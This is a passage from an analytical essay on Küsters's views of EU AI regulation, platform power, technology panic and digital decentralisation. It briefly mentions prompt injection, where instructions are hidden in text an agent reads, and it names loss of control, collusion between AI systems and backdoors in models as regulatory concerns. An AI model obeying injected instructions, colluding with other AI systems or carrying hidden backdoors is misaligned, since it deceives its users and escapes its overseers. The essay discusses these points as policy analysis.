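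Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, proposed a more lawyerly solution, drawing on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. They took "simplification" to mean resolving overlaps between rules without reducing protection. For example, the maker of an AI medical device must currently comply with both the medical-device rules and the AI Act's high-risk rules. They would make each sector's own law the main one for such products. They also recommended postponing the high-risk rules, clarifying who is responsible for an adapted model and giving small firms more support.

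This is close to Küsters's position on adapted models and small firms. But Hacker and colleagues largely blame particular articles that duplicate or contradict other laws, which legislators can amend one at a time, while Küsters blames the way the EU makes rules, so he thinks even a tidier Act would go out of date. The plan from Hacker and colleagues is easier to carry out and to judge afterwards. However, the interviews mostly show what bothers the people who have to comply, and the German AI Association supported the study, so it is better evidence of the difficulty of complying than of how much protection each rule provides.

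### Agents and systemic risk

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, show why Küsters worries about rules going out of date. In *Shadow AI as a Business Risk* (June 2026), he examined AI tools that employees use at work through private accounts and considered them a gateway for cyberattacks, especially once they include agents with wide powers. He reported that a full AI-run attack attempt cost only about 75 euros and that attackers needed less and less skill. He expected Chinese models to have abilities comparable to those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos within a year.

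Küsters found the AI Act ineffective in practice for AI agents. It covers them in principle, and developers of the underlying models must address the risk of misuse, but companies that offer agents have only general cybersecurity duties. He advised businesses to find out which AI tools their staff actually use and to warn them about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

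Küsters has understood systemic risk fairly consistently since 2022, mostly as ordinary failures that spread because many organisations depend on connected systems. The Act's concept is broader in some ways, as Recital 110 includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes, and links the danger to a model's capabilities and reach. The first draft of the Code also listed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the loss of control over autonomous models. Küsters included sections on loss of control and on collusion between AI systems in his comments, so he evidently considers such extreme scenarios a proper subject for regulation, but his own additions were more about how damage spreads.

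That emphasis still addresses a gap in EU rules. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, concluded that the rules should explicitly recognise collective risks to society, which build up across many uses of AI.

### Another technology panic?

Küsters's description of his postdoctoral project for Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin says he wants to use old newspapers, parliamentary speeches and court cases to trace people's hopes and fears about new technologies and how these affected regulation. His main tool is sentiment analysis, a method of scoring a text's tone that he had already tried on competition decisions.

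In his 2026 interview with the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, he drew a political lesson from this work. The debates about the steam engine, the telegraph and the early internet were "strikingly similar" to today's debate about AI, he said, and recognising that we are in another phase of "technology panic" would allow us to regulate AI more calmly. Spelled out, the argument seems to go like this:

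1. People greeted earlier technologies with the same mixture of hope and dread as they now show towards AI.
2. The dread was mostly exaggerated.
3. AI is similar enough to those technologies for the comparison to hold.
4. So the dread of AI is probably exaggerated too, and legislators can be calmer about it.

Küsters said the debates were similar and drew a lesson about calm, but he left out the steps connecting the two, which are the doubtful part of the argument.

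It is plausible that the debates sound alike, and his project should be able to test this. But sentiment analysis measures how frightened a writer sounds, and a justified warning can sound just like an unjustified one. Warnings about steam boilers, for example, were justified because boilers did explode. After an explosion at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, factory owners in the region founded an inspection association, a forerunner of today's TÜV. Steam power became safer partly because fear of it led people to act, and in such a case the alarm fades because it has helped reduce the danger.

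The record on jobs mostly supports his view that the old fears were exaggerated. Fleming (2018), in *Robots and Organization Studies*, pointed out that successive waves of computerisation had not brought the jobless future that many predicted. Ferschli (2025), in *Capitalism without Workers?*, found that employment in the car industry of the OECD countries rose steadily even as robots spread. But a historian who counts only the fears that faded will conclude that fears are usually exaggerated. A fair count would include asbestos and leaded petrol, where the people who worried were right.

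The early internet is also an awkward example for Küsters in particular, because he thinks regulators were too relaxed about it. In the same interview he complained that Europe had hardly prevented large platforms from buying up start-ups, and he has spent much of his career at cep working on the consequences.

It is harder to say whether AI is comparable to earlier technologies, and Küsters himself has given reasons to doubt it. In *Resisting or Rebooting the Rise of the Robots?* (Küsters and Poli, 2024), he and his cep colleague Eleonora Poli estimated that at least 10 per cent of occupations in affluent regions were at high risk of displacement, which could affect 20 million people in Europe, and that creative and highly skilled jobs were the most vulnerable. When cep presented the study, Küsters said that "for the first time, even well-educated workers" would have to fear for their jobs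 because of technological progress. If he is right, what happened to weavers and assembly-line workers is a poor guide to what will happen to lawyers and consultants.

In that study, Küsters and Poli proposed a new form of basic income as shared insurance against disruption. They preferred it to a tax on robots, which they thought would distort the economy more. The productivity gains from AI would pay for the basic income, which would help people retrain and keep up their spending.

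They acknowledged the difficulties, citing an OECD study which found that a basic income that cost the state nothing extra would have to be well below the poverty line and replace most existing benefits, so some poor people would lose out. They replied, in part, that AI might soon make such models' assumptions outdated. It might, but the state would still have to cover the cost of paying everyone. "Insurance" is also an odd name for a payment that people receive whether or not they lose their jobs. The conditional version they mention, which would go only to people below a certain income, fits the name better and would be cheaper.

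In his 2022 paper on crises, Küsters warned against trusting systems trained on the past when conditions change. Predicting the effects of AI from the steam engine, the telegraph and the internet carries the same risk, with only three cases to learn from. The lesson also depends on which past episode one picks, as his study of central bankers' speeches showed.

The history supports a more modest version of his claim. Public fear is poor evidence that a technology is dangerous, and legislators shouldn't pass a law just because newspapers are full of dread. But the history gives them no reason to expect that the danger is small. To judge that, they would need to know which past warnings came true, how long the harm took to appear and which rules reduced it. The court cases and parliamentary debates in his project could help answer those questions, probably better than the tone of newspapers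 can.

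## Platform power and the case for digital decentralisation

Küsters is concerned less with what the largest technology companies charge than with their influence over what people do. In his interview with the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, he contrasted the pricing power of earlier monopolists with the "behavioural power" of platforms. An algorithm that chooses someone's news, recommends products or judges their creditworthiness interferes with their autonomy, even if the service is free. Following the Finnish scholar Vili Lehdonvirta, Küsters compares these companies to states. They set rules, settle disputes through content moderation and collect fees that resemble taxes, but they don't answer to the people they govern.

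He builds a new theory of harm on this, an account of how conduct damages competition and whom it hurts. An authority would ask whether a platform restricts people's freedom of choice, manipulates their opinions or destroys the open market structure that innovation and democracy need in the long run.

Suppose a search engine puts its own price-comparison service at the top of the results and its rivals' on page four. Users pay nothing, so a test based only on the price to users would show no harm. A careful economist would also consider that shops may pass on the cost of advertising, and that worse results are a kind of price increase. But if the engine's own service is as good as the others, the economist has little reason to object. Küsters would still object, because rivals lose their visitors however good they are and new firms find it harder to enter the market. The facts were similar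 in *Google Shopping*, in which the Commission fined Google 2.4 billion euros.

The question about opinion is harder to apply, because every ranking puts something first and an authority has no neutral ranking to compare it with. A competition official who decided which search results were manipulative would also hold a kind of power that the Freiburg School had good reason to distrust. Media law and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on public debate, seem better suited to that question.

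### From open questions to fixed duties

Küsters sees the Digital Markets Act (DMA) as a step in the direction he favours because it aims at "fairness and contestability" instead of efficiency. In an ordinary abuse case, the Commission has to define a market, then prove that the company dominates it and that its conduct was abusive. It has to repeat this process for each platform. The DMA instead sets fixed duties in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. For example, they may not rank their own services above those of rivals, and they must let users remove most pre-installed apps.

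Critics of open-ended tests reply that companies can't tell beforehand what the law allows, and that an authority with several aims can justify almost any verdict. Apple's rule that apps must ask permission before tracking people, for example, gives users more control over their data but hurts smaller companies that depend on advertising. In 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple 150 million euros over how it had introduced the rule. Küsters's questions about choice and market structure lead to opposite conclusions about the rule, and he doesn't explain how to weigh them.

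This objection applies more to his three questions than to the DMA, whose duties are mostly specific. Böhm and Mestmäcker, who wanted the law to separate fair from unfair conduct in advance, would probably have preferred the list of duties too. Critics of the DMA tend to complain that it bans some things twice, costs money to comply with and leaves the scope of certain duties unclear.

Küsters is not alone in linking the DMA to ordoliberalism. Blaschczok (2023) examined its fairness rules in light of "dynamic ordoliberalism" in *Freiheit und Fairness*. In an expert statement to the Bundestag, Kuenstner treated the DMA as evidence more of general weaknesses in how competition law handles concentrated markets than of anything peculiar to platforms. If Kuenstner is right, Küsters may put too much weight on what is new about behavioural power, and other concentrated industries may need similar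 rules.

Küsters had already studied how these reforms came about in *Gestaltung des EU-Wettbewerbsrechts im digitalen Zeitalter* (Shaping EU Competition Law in the Digital Age), a book published in 2022, the year the EU adopted the DMA. According to the publication list at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, he used quantitative and qualitative methods to compare consultation procedures, an expert report and the latest reform plans.

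### Schumacher with a laptop

*Small is beautiful 2.0*, which Herder published in February 2026, is a much broader book. Küsters argues that digital technology can for the first time bring the advantages of small, decentralised units into a modern economy. A laptop and a 3D printer are now often enough to make and sell a product worldwide, which once took a factory. The book seemed to have no published reviews by early December 2026.

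The title comes from E. F. Schumacher's *Small is Beautiful* (1973). Schumacher was born in Bonn and worked for many years as an economic adviser to Britain's National Coal Board, a very large state enterprise. He thought economists judged everything by profit and output and so neglected questions about satisfying work and a good society. For poor countries he recommended "intermediate technologies", which would create jobs without copying Western industry. Möckel (2022), in *Auf der Suche nach ökonomischen Alternativen*, warned against reducing the book to the thesis that small is always beautiful. Schumacher assembled the book from loosely connected essays and lectures, and its title came from his publisher.

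Schumacher's admirers draw different conclusions from his work. Paech (2024), an economist who favours an economy without growth, praises him as a critic of blind mechanisation and places intermediate technology between pre-industrial poverty and today's digitalisation. Küsters wants more digital technology and rejects the "asceticism" of the degrowth movement. He can fairly draw on Schumacher's interest in tools that suit small groups, but it is less clear that Schumacher would have considered a smartphone such a tool.

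Küsters's first argument against bigness is that it creates fragility. In July 2024 a single software fault at the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers, forcing airlines to ground planes and hospitals to postpone operations. An outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 affected more than 2,000 companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than half of all high-performance chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to make the most advanced ones.

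These are good examples, but they mostly support variety. CrowdStrike's fault spread because so many organisations ran the same program, and a thousand small firms running it would have failed together. Open source does not guarantee safety either. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a free program maintained largely by volunteers, exposed a vast number of products at once. The laptop that Küsters's small producer relies on also contains chips from the concentrated industry he describes.

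He also draws on Hayek's argument that no government or company board can gather all the local knowledge a sound decision requires, and cites as evidence large projects that cost 50 to 200 per cent more than planned. But Hayek was mainly arguing against the central planning of whole economies. A big company still has to respond to prices, and a platform collects more local knowledge than any planner of Hayek's day could have. Küsters also blames the overruns on wishful accounting, which affects small projects too.

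His complaint about competition law is better founded. The Commission opened the *Google Shopping* case in 2010, fined Google in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. Küsters also cites a study of 191 acquisitions by technology giants between 2019 and 2025, which found that competition authorities never examined 184 of them. That figure doesn't show how many were harmful. His main point is that a fine leaves a company's data and economies of scale untouched, so Europe needs a "second track" of policies that help alternatives to grow. The DMA is faster than an abuse case, but it can't create a rival either.

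### Can small providers survive?

Network effects are the most obvious threat to the plan. A service becomes more useful as more people join, which attracts developers, whose products attract still more people. Küsters describes this mechanism himself and concludes that size results from particular market structures and isn't inevitable. Whether he is right depends largely on whether small services can connect with one another.

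Suppose, as a rough measure, that a network's value depends on how many pairs of users can reach each other. A network of n users has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 users on one network form 499,500. Split into ten separate networks of 100, they form only 49,500, about 90 per cent fewer. If the ten networks exchange messages, all 499,500 pairs can reach each other again. Open standards therefore matter more to Küsters's programme than keeping networks small.

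Email is a working decentralised system in which anyone can run a mail server, but a few large providers handle much of the traffic because filtering spam and fending off attacks cost less per user at scale. *Decentralized Social Media Platforms* (Staschen, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) recommends decentralised networks as an alternative to the dominant platforms. These networks would face similar costs for moderation.

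Küsters is too generous to some existing platforms. He credits Etsy, the marketplace for handmade goods, with removing costly middlemen. But Etsy is itself a middleman, and in 2022 it raised its fee on each sale from 5 to 6.5 per cent, which led thousands of sellers to go on strike. His warning that companies try to narrow access to markets also applies to Etsy.

Küsters's main example of a modern economy full of small firms is Japan, where he spent three weeks in the autumn of 2024. More than 99 per cent of Japanese companies are small or medium-sized, but the same is true in the EU. In Japan they provide over 70 per cent of jobs. He attributes the country's small shops partly to a 1974 law that required a laborious permit for every large new store and gave residents a veto, along with tax relief and cheap loans.

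So the shops he admired owe a good deal to protection from competitors, and very little to digital technology. A veto on new stores is also awkward for an ordoliberal to praise, since it keeps rivals out however well they serve customers. Küsters argues that ageing, deflation and difficult monetary policy caused Japan's slow growth, not its many small firms. That may be true, but shoppers may still have paid higher prices. The shops may be worth the higher prices for the company and local character they provide, which is closer to what Schumacher cared about, but that is a different argument from saying that small units are as efficient as large ones.

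### Blockchain and the metaverse

A blockchain is a record kept jointly by many computers so that no single one can secretly alter it. "Smart contracts" are programs that run on it and can, for example, release a payment automatically. Küsters expects them to make many banks, notaries and platform operators unnecessary, to document supply chains and to protect elections from manipulation, but he acknowledges fraud and the high energy use of some networks.

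The technology protects an entry after someone has made it, but it can't verify that the coffee was really organic or that malware didn't change a vote on the voter's phone. People also still have to decide hard cases. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained tens of millions of dollars. Most of the Ethereum community then agreed to rewrite the record and return the money. Küsters wants democratic institutions to be able to intervene when automated decisions go wrong, but smart contracts are meant to run without intervention. *Governance or Mythology?*, a 2025 book chapter on organisations like The DAO, treats how they distribute power and whether they are legitimate as open questions.

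The metaverse, a set of connected virtual spaces, is the weakest of his five technologies, and the book's argument would lose almost nothing without the chapter on it. Küsters imagines craftspeople showing their work there to buyers around the world, with open standards preventing any company from taking control. Meta renamed itself after the idea in 2021 and has since lost tens of billions of dollars on it. An open version might turn out better, but craftspeople with websites have little reason to wait for it.

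### Small models and large laboratories

Small language models are a more serious proposition. Küsters gives the example of Microsoft's Phi-4, which runs on a mid-range laptop, so a town hall or clinic could use it without sending sensitive data elsewhere. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Stored at four bits each, Phi-4's 14 billion parameters take up 7 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory, whereas a model with 671 billion would take up about 335 gigabytes.

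*Frugal AI*, from the Luxembourg research institute LIST, describes a comparison in which a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters beat one with 671 billion on a qualifying exam for the US Math Olympiad. Microsoft had trained the small model to reason like a large one. The result supports Küsters on cost, but the method required somebody to build a large model first. Bosch (2026), in *The case for small*, expects small, specialised models to serve most business needs best, which is plausible for sorting invoices or answering routine questions.

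Long tasks are different because errors add up. If a model gets 99 per cent of steps right and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models could complete, with a 50 per cent success rate, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Firms that want this kind of work done can't use Phi-4 for it.

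Küsters often mentions small and open models together, but open models can be large. Mistral, the French company he recommends as a European alternative, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, Küsters advised against using Chinese models because they might contain hidden backdoors and reproduce state propaganda. European users who follow this advice therefore give up some performance. His concern is reasonable, though a buyer can't easily rule out a backdoor in an American or European model either.

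Küsters had wanted the Code of Practice to require developers to monitor their models after release. Openness also makes this harder, because developers can't see how people use copies running on private laptops. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* calls for separate investment in safety alongside open models, before their capabilities advance much further.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic in December 2026, is somewhat encouraging for Küsters. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. If ideas matter more than computing power, a small laboratory with good ideas has a chance of competing. But laboratories keep many of their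 best ideas secret, and Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The 10^26 figure is also ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk, so training a model below it can still be far beyond the reach of a medium-sized firm.

### What governments should buy

For the second track, Küsters mainly wants governments to fund open source as basic infrastructure, to give local authorities and smaller firms money and legal freedom to test cooperative platforms or shared AI systems, and to favour open standards when they buy software. He expects a market to develop if the state becomes a reliable customer for products such as OpenDesk, an open-source office suite. He points to the International Criminal Court, which has moved away from Microsoft's office software.

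Open source is the soundest part of the programme because it is already widely used. According to the European Commission's *Europe’s Open-Source AI Landscape*, over half of developers regularly rely on open models, datasets and tools. The usual difficulty is paying for maintenance. In June 2026 Küsters, Eckhardt and Kullas, in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, welcomed a proposed fund for maintaining open-source software but considered its budget of 2 billion euros over seven years small. The fund's annual budget would be about 0.1 per cent of the 264 billion euros that, by their figures, Europe spends on proprietary IT each year.

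The EU is spending far more on large-scale computing. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in Dublin in November 2026 that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about 30 billion euros, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. Küsters's book criticises spending billions on gigantic data centres while neglecting the social structures around them. Yet since small models learn from large ones, Europe probably needs some big machines if it wants small models of its own. For his purposes, the important question is who gets to use them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* proposes a family of open foundation models under democratic control, which anyone could adapt. This would centralise the expensive training and decentralise the use, and it looks more practical than asking every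 town to build its own model from scratch.

Küsters's positions on procurement don't fit together well. In the March 2026 interview, he wanted governments to ask which supplier strengthens "local sovereignty and open standards". Three months later, he and colleagues wanted to limit sovereignty requirements in procurement to narrowly defined security-related areas. They noted that cloud prices had fallen for two decades and warned that preferences produce "protected industries, not competitive ones". Yet for chips, they asked for binding preferences for European hardware, provided it competes on quality.

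Part of the conflict disappears if one separates open standards from the supplier's nationality. Requiring an open file format widens competition because any supplier can adopt it, while requiring a European supplier narrows competition. "Open" also needs a definition. TNO's *Open and European language models* (2026) supports such models for the Dutch government but notes that providers largely decide for themselves what counts as open or European.

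Küsters's view of the United States has become less trusting, or at least his emphasis has changed. *Challenges to Transatlantic Digital Infrastructure* (Küsters, Wolf and Poli, 2024) covered the undersea cables that carry over 99 per cent of internet traffic and made seven proposals, including more cable routes, joint financing with the United States and better protection in the Baltic. The paper treated the growing cable networks of Google and Facebook as an opportunity for cooperation, whereas in the book Küsters counts both companies' owners among the giants that dominate digital infrastructure.

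The need for protection has, if anything, grown. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* counts at least 11 Baltic cables cut in 2024 and 2025. Cooperation has also become harder. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) describes a transatlantic "trust deficit", and Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* reports that American officials have pressed the EU to discuss the DMA as a trade barrier.

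In the 2024 paper, Küsters and his co-authors also found that private companies had not widely adopted Gaia-X, a European project to link many separate cloud services into one network. Gaia-X is close to what Küsters means by decentralisation, and it had political support and a sensible design but still did not attract enough customers, so the approach he favours in the book could face the same problem.

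Sovereignty and decentralisation can also conflict. In *Wege zur gemeinwohlorientierten, gerechten und selbstbestimmten Gestaltung digitaler Infrastrukturen*, Singh proposes a strategy much like Küsters's, combining strict competition law with public and cooperative alternatives. But Singh rejects the language of sovereignty where it means returning central control to states, the EU or European companies. A single European cloud giant would make Europe less dependent on American providers, but small firms would still depend on one company.
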